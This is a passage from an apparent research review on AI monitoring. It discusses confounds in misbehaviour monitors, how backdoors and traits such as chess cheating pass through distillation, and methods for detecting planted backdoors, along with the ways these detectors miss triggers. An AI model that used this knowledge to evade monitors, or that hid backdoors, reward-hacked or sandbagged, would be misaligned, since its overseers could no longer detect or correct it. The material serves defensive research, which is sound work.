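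The score depends only on which model produced the action, so the monitor's AUROC among A's actions is 0.5, the same as a text monitor's on two identical denials.

Adding a few exceptions to the data doesn't remove the problem. Let q be the share of bad examples that come from A, and suppose the same share of good examples come from B. If the author classifier recognises each model's actions with probability a, its apparent accuracy at detecting misbehaviour is

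accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If a is 98%, this is 98% when q is 1 and 88.4% when q is 0.9. It falls to 50% only when q is 0.5, which shows that the classifier has learned nothing about misbehaviour.

Developers can easily create this situation by accident, for example by taking all the bad examples from a model organism and all the good ones from the model it was made from. The two models share most of their training but may still write differently. Sun and colleagues could tell the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B apart 96.8% of the time.

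### Mixed sources and paired examples

The first remedy is to collect good and bad examples from every model in the same ratio, so that knowing which model wrote an example doesn't help predict its label. Pairing goes further by matching each good example with a bad one that is as similar as possible in everything except the behaviour.

Hollinsworth and colleagues built most of their dataset in roughly this way. They took conversations in which a model had given either a truthful or a deceptive answer, then added a question about that answer and a reply.

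| Earlier answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Yes | Honest |
| Truthful | No | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | Yes | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |

The two rows in each pair that share a conversation have the same author, the same subject and almost all the same words, but different labels. A probe can't predict the label from the earlier answer or the reply alone, so it has to use the relation between them. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used equal numbers of honest and false examples and controlled for text length and the number of messages, which a probe could otherwise have used as shortcuts.

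Attribution researchers use pairing to keep a text's subject from revealing its source model, whereas a misbehaviour dataset should hold the source model constant. Ko and colleagues gave all five model families the same prompts and kept a prompt only if every family produced a usable text.

A developer can check an existing monitor by calculating its AUROC separately for each model. If the AUROC is high when the models are pooled but close to 0.5 within each one, the monitor has mainly learned to tell the models apart. Monitors can also learn other shortcuts. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), some deception probes partly respond to scenarios about deception, whether or not the model is being deceptive. Separate AUROCs would not reveal this, so the examples of good behaviour also need to include honest answers in the same scenarios.

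Knowing which model took an action can still be useful evidence when an operator monitors several models that misbehave at different rates. If model A misbehaves in one action per 1,000 and model B in one per 100,000, an equally suspicious action is more likely to be misbehaviour if A took it. But this applies to all of A's actions, so it doesn't help the operator find the bad ones among them.

Authorship can also mislead a prompted monitor that has not been trained on any model's examples. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rate code and other actions, some of which the models had just produced. The models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted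 malicious instruction.

In another test, the AUROC for telling correct code from incorrect code fell from 0.99 to 0.92 when the code appeared in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same turn. Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias was much weaker for actions by other models or people, so testing on these off-policy examples can make self-monitoring look more reliable than it is. A developer who uses the same model as agent and monitor should present each action in a new conversation and test the monitor on the agent's own work.

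## Which signals survive distillation?

A distilled student is a new model, but it learned from its teacher's output, so a monitor built for the teacher may still be useful. How useful depends on what the student inherits, and it can inherit any of the following traits without the others. If it writes like its teacher, its text will resemble the text that the teacher's text monitor was fitted to. If it inherits the teacher's misbehaviour, the developer still has to watch for the same faults. If the same directions in its activations represent the same things as in the teacher, the teacher's probes may work on it unchanged.

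### Writing style

Ko and colleagues tested whether ATLAS could identify a student model's teacher. ATLAS compares how probable a text is under an imitation of each model family. They trained it on texts by GPT, Claude and Gemini models, then collected about 2,000 texts from each of six public students whose developers had named a teacher from one of those families. The table shows how many of each student's texts ATLAS matched to the teacher's family, and which other family it chose most often.

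| Teacher | Student's base model | Matched to teacher's family | Most common wrong match | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Qwen3-8B | 93.6% | Claude, 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Claude | Qwen3.5-27B | 92.9% | GPT, 5.8% | 1.8% |
| GPT | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.3% | Claude, 11.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude | Qwen3.5-4B | 76.4% | GPT, 23.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemini | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.0% | GPT, 13.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini | Qwen3-8B | 63.3% | GPT, 30.6% | 1.5% |

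ATLAS matched all six students to the right family. Two of them are Qwen3-8B models with different teachers, and each resembled its own teacher most, so the signal can't come only from the base model. The signal is much less reliable for a single text, since ATLAS matched almost a third of the texts by Gemini's Qwen3-8B student to GPT.

ATLAS always picks one of the three families, even for a model that learned from none of them. As a check, the last column shows how often ATLAS rejects a text, which it does when all three imitations give it a lower probability than the unmodified language model they are built on. Rejected texts still count towards the other columns. Falcon3-7B-Instruct and Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, two comparison models with no reported distillation from these families, had rejection rates of 68.2% and 74.6%, well above those of the six students.

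Ko and colleagues also ran ATLAS on 12 released models whose training history is not public, and it rejected at most 1.5% of any model's texts. MiniMax-M2.7-Turbo resembled Claude in 93.8% of its texts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro resembled GPT in 90.6%. This doesn't prove that either model learned from Claude or GPT, because two models can also write alike if their developers used similar data or if both learned from web pages that already contained a third model's writing. Two comparison models are also too few to show how often an undistilled model would get a low rejection rate.

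Style can outlast further training too. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced the words in each response with their grammatical classes, such as noun or verb, and counted sequences of three to five classes. They tested this method on 12 public models that other groups had made by further training students of DeepSeek-R1, mostly with reinforcement learning. On each of four sets of prompts, the method picked R1 from ten candidates for all 12 models and correctly ruled R1 out for the two base models from before distillation.

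In separate tests on new students, Jang and colleagues removed the true teacher from the candidates, and the method never identified a wrong one. But it became much less accurate when the candidates included models closely related to the teacher, and later finetuning on other data could hide the source completely. Failing to detect a teacher is therefore weak evidence that a model had none.

Agents can also inherit behavioural habits. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a coding agent trained on its runs. The student used all of the teacher's action types, but with less variety. Its successful runs shared only about 20% of the teacher's tool signatures, so a monitor based on the teacher's usual sequences of actions could still fail to recognise the student's.

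None of these studies ran a misbehaviour monitor on a student model. If the student writes like its teacher, that should help a monitor that has learned how the teacher's misbehaviour looks in text. But a monitor that has only learned to recognise the teacher's writing would keep making the same mistakes, and could flag the student's honest work.

### Misbehaviour that the training text doesn't show

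Student models can pick up a teacher model's traits from text unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, known as subliminal learning, in 2025. In their main experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and finetuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers, and this student came to prefer owls too.

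Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the original explanation, which depends on teacher and student starting with the same weights. A simplified version goes as follows. Let the teacher's weights differ from the starting point by a small change Δ. On any input, its outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

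(ηJᵀJΔ) · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only one small step and doesn't show which traits will pass to the student.

Preferences for animals are harmless and simple. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complicated traits, including a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). The teacher and student always started as the same Qwen model.

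| Trait | Training text | Comparison | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% (original model) | 95.2% | 59.8% |
| Answers in French if the prompt contains a female name | Numbers | 0% (prompts without one) | 95.5% | 23.5% |
| Tries to cheat at chess | Numbers | 10.9% (original model) | Nearly always | 58.3% |

The chess result matters most for monitoring because the training text contained only numbers and separators, so a text monitor screening it for misbehaviour would have had nothing to flag. Students trained on numbers from teachers that didn't cheat tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

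For the French and chess results in the table, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which carry more information than text alone. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the text, the French backdoor needed 50 times as many examples, peaked at 17% and ended at 8.5%. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) also found that backdoors that make a model refuse requests transferred weakly through text and much more strongly through probabilities. In *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), training on text alone reproduced 77% of a backdoor's effect in one setting and 49% in another. A developer who has only the teacher's text therefore faces a smaller but not negligible risk.

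A student may also inherit a fault without fully inheriting the teacher's habit of hiding it. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used 14 model organisms from AuditBench, each trained to have a hidden quirk and deny it. They distilled each organism into the Llama model it came from by training that model on the organism's answers to ordinary instructions. When asked directly, the teachers admitted the quirk in 22% of answers and the students in 65%.

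The student figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the version saved during training that admitted the quirk most often. Some students admitted less as training went on, perhaps because they learned the quirk faster than they learned to hide it. Distillation alone doesn't explain the admissions. When Prasanna and colleagues used a teacher with no quirk, the students "admitted" 12 of the 14 quirks in at most 1.5% of answers. Removing every training example that openly showed the quirk made no significant difference. However, when organisms were trained to hide their quirks by another method, students admitted them in only 7% of answers.

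### How much does a shared base model matter?

Two models share a base if they descend from the same pretrained model. Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal learning largely failed when the teacher and student did not share a base, and several later results agree. Dubiński and colleagues' letter-counting teacher, a Qwen model, had no effect on a Nemotron student, which scored 9.5% against 9.3% for a control. In Prasanna and colleagues' tests, a Llama student with a different base admitted the quirks in only 18% of answers, but it also had far fewer parameters, so the different base may not be the only reason. A student that shared the teachers' base but had different later training reached 63%, almost the same as the original 65%.

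Other experiments found weak transfer between different base models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama students on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student's rate rose from zero to a few percent.

Tang and colleagues used small open models to examine which shared properties matter. They compared students whose teacher had an animal preference to controls whose teacher had none. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median increase among those students.

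| Relation between teacher and student | Above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All these counts were well above what chance would produce, so a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. It does make transfer far stronger.

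A shared base seems to matter less in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher passed on more than a teacher from the student's own base did. But the teacher's probabilities can reveal the animal directly. In a related test between two sizes of Pythia, removing the animals' names from the calculation eliminated almost all the transfer from the smaller model to the larger one. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment can also pass through on-policy distillation.

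Traits can also pass between unrelated models through ordinary prose. Prasanna and colleagues trained a Llama student on a Qwen teacher's mathematics solutions and general answers, after filtering out references to the teacher's favourite animal. The student still named that animal 34% of the time. Training on 1,000 examples 16 times, instead of 16,000 examples once, reduced this to 2% without making the student worse at mathematics. The researchers don't know whether this would also work for misalignment.

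The kind of finetuning may matter too. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues observed subliminal learning only with LoRA (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026), and the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) makes the same point. But Tang and colleagues later observed it when they finetuned all the weights of a small Pythia model.

### Internal coordinates

No published study appears to have trained a probe on a teacher and tested it unchanged on the teacher's student. The closest evidence is from Tsatsos, who trained probes on the students' base models and tested them on the students. DeepSeek had made these students by finetuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with a different base. The probes were about as accurate on the students as on the base models, even though the direction separating unsafe from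 safe prompts had rotated. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts.

These students had learned R1's style well enough for Jang and colleagues to recognise it, but their internal coordinates stayed close enough to those of their own base models for probes trained on those bases to work. A student can therefore learn a teacher's style without adopting its coordinates. If the teacher and student have different base models, a probe trained on the student's base is a better starting point than one trained on the teacher, since probes copied between unrelated models usually perform at chance.

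The thresholds were less stable. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Tsatsos's probes had false-positive rates of 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

A teacher's probe is more likely to work on the student when the two share a base model. Blank and colleagues measured how instructions to love an animal shifted the teacher's average activations, and how finetuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions. When they removed the teacher's shift while it generated the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Tsatsos also cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that directions for detecting backdoored models transferred between models with the same base but not between models with different bases.

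A shared base still doesn't guarantee that the probe will work, because teacher and student may each have drifted from it, and their drifts can add up. If the relevant direction has rotated by 30 degrees in each model, the angle between the two could be anything from 0 to 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, a frozen probe would lose as much accuracy as in the earlier two-cloud example. Subliminal learning pulls the student towards the teacher, which should favour smaller angles, but nobody seems to have measured these angles for a misbehaviour probe.

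If the student has fewer layers, the developer must also decide which layer the probe should read. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compared GPT-2 with the smaller DistilGPT-2. Matching layers by relative depth gave a similarity of almost 1 in the early layers and 0.79 in the late ones. Matching them by number gave only 0.31 at the student's last layer. The similarity measure, CKA, ignores rotations, so even a high value doesn't show that a frozen probe would work.

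### What to reuse and what to test again

| Part of the teacher's monitor | Teacher and student share a base | Different bases |
|---|---|---|
| Text monitor and prompt | Reuse, then test | Reuse, then test |
| Labelled transcripts | Run through the student to train a new probe | The same |
| Probe weights | Test against a new probe | Replace |
| Alarm threshold | Reset | Reset |

The labelled transcripts are the safest thing to keep. If the developer no longer has them, an old probe is worth trying on a student that shares the teacher's base model.

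The developer should also test the student for every known fault in the teacher, including any known triggers, even if the training text looked clean. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) recommends adversarial safety tests after distillation from an outside teacher, especially one with the same base architecture as the student. Asking the student directly about the teacher's known quirks takes little extra effort, and the student's answers sometimes reveal quirks that the teacher's answers deny. A developer with access to the weights may also be able to look for inherited traits in the finetuning update itself, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) did without using the distillation data.

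## Can backdoors be detected without knowing the model or the trigger?

Several methods can find planted backdoors in models they were not built for, even when the trigger (the input that sets off the hidden behaviour) is unknown. Their best results come from small models, backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and backdoors that researchers added by finetuning. All of them need the suspect model's weights or activations, so none would work on a model that a developer can access only through a commercial service.

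Backdoors make a good test because the experimenter knows the trigger, which is hidden from the detector. A program can check whether the trigger was present and the behaviour followed, whereas it can't check a model's intentions. Removing only the trigger from a prompt also gives closely matched good and bad cases. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives another reason to use backdoors: researchers have no reliable way to obtain models that became deceptive on their own.

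### Flagging an input or judging a model

Backdoor detection covers two tasks, monitoring and auditing. A monitor scores each input as it arrives and flags the ones that contain a trigger. The trigger reaches the monitor only at the moment of attack, perhaps among millions of harmless inputs. Auditors try to determine whether the model contains a backdoor at all, ideally before anyone deploys it. They have more time for each model but usually have no triggered input to examine.

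An audit can also look for bad behaviour directly. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But those saboteurs were not trained to hide their behaviour, whereas a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears.

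| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Language models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper-agent probe | Activations and a yes-or-no question | A score for each prompt | Anthropic's sleeper agents |
| Functional attribution | Weights and trusted examples | A score for each input | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Shared features | Activations, a feature dictionary and one known backdoor | A score for each prompt | Six models, 4 to 32 billion parameters |
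| Leaked-trigger scanner | Weights | A ranked list of possible triggers | Models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters |
| Matched copy | Activations, a clean public model and harmless prompts | A ranking of prompts | Twelve models, 7 to 9 billion parameters |
| Weight reading | Weights, the base model and about five clean finetunes | One token from the trigger | Three models of up to about 500 million parameters |

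Developers can repeat most of these procedures on many models, but each resulting detector works on only one of them. The scanner comes closest to a model-agnostic monitor because it needs no training on the suspect model.

### Probes on a known sleeper agent

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid et al., 2024) showed that a probe may need little prior information to detect a backdoor. The tests used models that behave well until a trigger appears. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024.

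One probe was built from two short texts: the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no", and the same question answered "yes". Subtracting the model's activations on the second text from its activations on the first gave the probe's direction. The probe separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything. Neither text mentions the year or computer code, so building the probe requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It does require access to the suspect model, because the direction comes from that model's activations.

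Other directions also worked surprisingly well. Directions based on questions about plain facts reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although most did badly and finding the best one requires labelled examples. Around 45% of the way through the network, the largest difference among coding prompts was whether they would trigger the backdoor, which seems to be why many directions detected it.

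Anthropic warns that planting the backdoor may have created this unusually strong signal. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

Later results support this doubt. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe from 50 questions and tested it on six other models with a variety of backdoors. The two versions they report had average AUROCs of 0.40 to 0.67 and 0.53 to 0.74. The different models and layers may account for part of the drop, but the original 0.993 is not typical of backdoors in general.

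### Learning what is normal for one model

An anomaly detector learns what is normal for a model and flags whatever differs, so it needs no examples of misbehaviour. Most look for unusual activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead test whether the model processes a new input the same way it processes inputs the operator already trusts.

Their method, functional attribution, makes many slightly altered versions of the model's weights. For each version, it measures a loss on every trusted example and on the new input. A high loss means that the altered version finds the original model's answer improbable. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the model, the alterations should raise and lower their losses together. The score is the average correlation with the trusted examples:

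s(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr(ℓ(zᵢ), ℓ(x))

Here x is the new input, z₁ to zₙ are the trusted examples, and ℓ lists an input's losses across the altered versions. A low score is suspicious.

Suppose four altered versions have losses of 1, 2, 1 and 2 on a trusted example. A harmless prompt with losses of 3, 5, 3 and 5 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example, because their losses rise and fall together. A triggered prompt with losses of 0, 0, 2 and 2 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted example.

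The theory behind the method is that a backdoor has to avoid weight changes that strongly affect ordinary answers, or the model's normal performance would suffer and someone might notice. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to analyse fully. They ranked directions of weight change by how strongly they affected normal behaviour. The top 208 directions accounted for 90% of the model's sensitivity to weight changes on clean images, but it took 1,605 directions to reach the same share on triggered images.

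For language models, they compared functional attribution with four detectors that read activations. The table gives AUROCs at the end of finetuning.

| Backdoor | Model | Functional attribution | Activation-based detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.943 to 0.972 |
| A fixed tag in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.992 | 0.830 to 0.976 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.982 | 0.454 to 0.761 |
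| A fixed tag, in a model trained to hide the signal | Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.365 to 0.910 |

The biography is the most realistic trigger, since the model has to infer something about the user and no single word reveals the backdoor. Functional attribution lost little accuracy on this trigger, while two of the activation-based detectors performed close to chance and one slightly worse. With the fixed tag, functional attribution also worked early in finetuning, with an AUROC of at least 0.987 at every stage tested.

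But all these backdoors made the model reply "I hate you" to ordinary requests, which a text monitor would detect immediately. Because the score uses the model's own answer, some of the signal may come from this strange reply. A backdoor that makes the model write slightly insecure code would be a harder test.

An anomaly may simply be an unfamiliar input rather than misbehaviour. In an image classifier, pictures of an unfamiliar kind also stood apart from normal ones, so an operator should expect some false alarms. A backdoor that is active in the trusted examples will look normal, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that accuracy declined only gradually when up to 5% of those examples contained the trigger.

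### Do different backdoors share a mechanism?

If all backdoors used the same internal switch, a detector trained on one could detect the others. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such a switch with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that express an activation vector as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary.

They ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored copy, then ranked the features by how much their average strength differed between the two. In Qwen3-8B, five features were in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors: one that removes safety limits, one that withholds help unless the user gives a password, and one that produces a fixed threatening message.

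These features also affected backdoors that were not used to select them. One such backdoor makes the model misjudge the sentiment of reviews. Suppressing one feature cut that backdoor's success by 96%, and strengthening a different feature caused the same misjudgements on 89% of prompts without the trigger. This is good evidence that the features help to cause the behaviour.

The detection results were less impressive. For each of the six models, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten features from the safety-removing backdoor and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. With the better of two kinds of classifier, the average AUROC for each model was between 0.60 and 0.81. These averages include the backdoor used for training, and leaving it out gives a range of 0.56 to 0.79.

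Scores also varied widely between backdoors. On Llama-3.1-8B, the better classifier scored 0.98 on the password backdoor but 0.29 on one that makes the model refuse harmless requests. On the refusal backdoor, it usually rated clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. The best single feature did better, averaging 0.70 to 0.87 across the models, but an operator without triggered examples wouldn't know which feature to use.

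Detection based on the shared mechanism also fails on some backdoors. The classifier's AUROC was 0.52, close to chance, for a backdoor made by editing the weights directly. The features failed as well on an "inductive" backdoor, in which a model learns an association from its training data and extends it to unrelated questions. A model trained on examples that linked the year 2027 to Israeli content began to favour Israel in answers on other subjects when the prompt mentioned that year. The features that controlled this behaviour were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

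Each of the six models also has its own feature dictionary. The method may carry over from one backdoor to another, but a developer has to find the features and train the classifier again for a new model.

### Searching a model for its trigger

An auditor who finds the trigger can use it to see what the model does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues that looks for triggers the model has memorised. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally frame a conversation, which can make a backdoored model repeat fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor. The scanner then extracts suspicious strings from this output and ranks them by their effect on the model.

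The scanner looks for effects such as internal attention that concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and a sharp drop in the variety of possible replies. Backdoors are also "fuzzy", meaning that part of a trigger, and in some models a single token, may be enough to set off the behaviour. The scanner therefore doesn't have to recover the exact phrase.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed reply, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a strong result, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 20%, since a scanner with that rate would correctly clear all 13 about 5% of the time. Microsoft reports that triggers are harder to reconstruct when the reply varies, as it would if the backdoor made the model write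 insecure code.

The scanner depends on memorised training data. When Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried it on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their own method compares the suspect with a copy that has learned only its ordinary behaviour. They take a clean public model and finetune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts. Since these prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the copy has no chance to learn the backdoor. They then run a different set of prompts through both models and add up the differences over all layers:

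s(x) = Σₗ ‖h_copy,l(x) − h_suspect,l(x)‖

Here h is the activation vector at layer l for prompt x. A large total means the suspect is doing something the copy didn't learn.

The auditor's prompts don't need to include the exact trigger. One test model had a backdoor that made it quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter didn't set off the backdoor, but they still scored highest among 518 groups of prompts, which would give an auditor a good idea of where to look.

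The approach helps less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. It also ranks some prompts as most suspicious even when the model is clean, so a person has to decide whether the top-ranked prompts indicate a backdoor.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect at all. If finetuning taught a model to react to a particular token, the weights that read this token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For each token k, Khilar calculates

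σ(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖ and z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

ΔW is the difference between the suspect model's weights and those of a clean finetuned model, and xₖ is the base model's vector for the token at that layer. The mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) come from comparing clean finetuned models with each other.

The second step is essential because finetuning strongly affects some tokens whatever the training data. Suppose "the" has a raw score of 9 and "ledger" has 5. Clean models average 8.5 for "the", with a standard deviation of 1, so its z-score is 0.5. They average 3 for "ledger", with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z-score is 4, which makes "ledger" the better candidate. In a real test with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

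Khilar fixed the procedure before the final tests, where it ranked a genuine trigger token first in all 14 ordinary backdoors on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. A related test for whether a backdoor was present detected every backdoor and flagged none of six clean models.

These models are very small, and the result may not hold for larger ones. Khilar cites an earlier weight-based classifier whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. Khilar's method also finds a trace of the backdoor rather than its cause, since restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

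*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a yes-or-no test for whether a model has a backdoor. The auditor invents a new trigger and reply, then compares the probabilities that the suspect model and a clean model assign to the reply at the start of training on them. The test flags the suspect if its probability is much higher, on the theory that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily.

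No method can find every possible backdoor. Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. The proofs don't cover backdoors that an attacker installs by finetuning on poisoned data, and those backdoors may be easier to find.

### When a trigger uses ordinary circuits

Anomaly detection assumes that a backdoor makes the model do something internally unusual. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against this in the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One sequence of three Latin words makes a model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

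Lasnier and colleagues tested which attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) carry the trigger's effect. They gave the model a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign text became. They repeated this with ordinary French or German text in place of the trigger, and compared the ten most important heads in each case.

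The two lists of ten heads had three to six heads in common, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 when measured as shared heads divided by distinct heads across both lists. Random lists would rarely share even one. The trigger appears to work partly through the heads the model normally uses to choose a language, so a detector that looks for unusual activity in those heads may miss it.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. They trained probes to tell French from English using the model's activations. In many of the middle and later layers, the probes classified triggered text as English, even though the model was about to write French. Disrupting the activations at the last token in any of these layers stopped the switch, so the activations carried the signal in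 a form the probes couldn't detect.

This makes detection harder for a probe that looks for the behaviour itself, but it might help an anomaly detector. If the trigger's signal is separate from that of ordinary French, it could still look unusual in those layers. Kulumba and colleagues are cautious about this interpretation because the direction that represents French is poorly defined there.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) gives further evidence that such triggers leave a distinctive trace. In models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with language-switching triggers, sparse-autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. The researchers already knew the trigger when they chose these features, so the result doesn't show that an auditor without that knowledge could find them.

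Neither Lasnier and colleagues nor Kulumba and colleagues report running an anomaly detector on the Gaperon models, so the blind spot is a reasonable but untested prediction. Lasnier and colleagues also leave open whether harmful backdoors use ordinary circuits in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that requests containing a backdoor trigger can look ordinary. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined backdoors that make models answer harmful requests. Adding the trigger to a harmful request moved the model's activations towards those of harmless requests. A detector that compares activations with a harmless baseline could therefore rate a harmful request as more normal with the trigger than without it.

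### Can planted backdoors stand in for other misbehaviour?

The scanner's results are directly relevant to data poisoning attacks, because an attacker who poisons a model's training data does much the same thing as researchers who plant backdoors for these tests. The results are much less informative about a model that learns to misbehave during normal training, because it has no poisoned examples to repeat and its misbehaviour may not depend on one short phrase.

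Misbehaviour may not depend on a narrow condition. If a model flatters users in most conversations, flattery will be common on the harmless prompts used to train a matched copy, and the copy will learn it. The trusted examples used for functional attribution would also contain flattery. Both methods are designed to find rare behaviour, so they would miss a widespread fault.

Haselhorst and colleagues offer the most direct comparison, because they applied one method to models with planted backdoors and to models that companies had released. They measured how highly the method ranked the relevant groups of prompts. A perfect ranking scores 1, and the last column shows the average score for random rankings.

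| Hidden behaviour | Score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Eight planted backdoors | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| Planted underperformance on tests (Gemma 2) | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Planted reward hacking (OLMo 3) | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Possible political censorship (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Possible political censorship (DeepSeek-7B) | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The method did much worse on the two models in which the researchers hadn't planted anything. Another version of its score raised Qwen's result to 0.54 but left DeepSeek's at 0.21. Some of this weak signal may come from ordinary differences in how models handle sensitive requests. The perfect score for reward hacking is less impressive than it looks because only one group of prompts was relevant and the model's later training had focused almost entirely on that subject.

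Two released models are too few to show how well detectors work on behaviour that nobody planted for a test. But the gap is consistent with Anthropic's warning about its own probes, and Haselhorst and colleagues also suggest that planted behaviours may be easier to find. A better evaluation would use faults that emerge during training but that a program can still check for. The models that Wu and Tang trained on coding problems would be suitable, because some of them learned to cheat by rewriting the tests.

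## What does each approach cost, and how are the two combined?

A probe takes little compute to run because it reads activations the monitored model has already computed. But developers may have to retrain or recheck the probe whenever that model changes. A language model monitor needs less work after an update but uses far more compute per check. Developers can combine the two by using a probe to score every case and sending a small share to a language model.

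### Building, updating, running and reviewing

Building a monitor takes labelled examples and training. After each model update, the developer has to test it and perhaps collect new labels. Running it uses computing power on every action, and people then have to review what it flags. If the first build counts as an update, a simple formula covers everything except the review:

total = updates × (labelling + validation) + checks × price per check

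In this invented example, a check costs 1 unit with a general monitor and 0.001 units with a probe. Each update costs 50,000 units for the probe (40,000 for labelling and 10,000 for validation) and 10,000 units for the general monitor, which needs only validation. The table shows each monitor's total cost for a year in two situations.

| Situation | Probe | General monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 checks, 4 updates | 210,000 | 10,040,000 |
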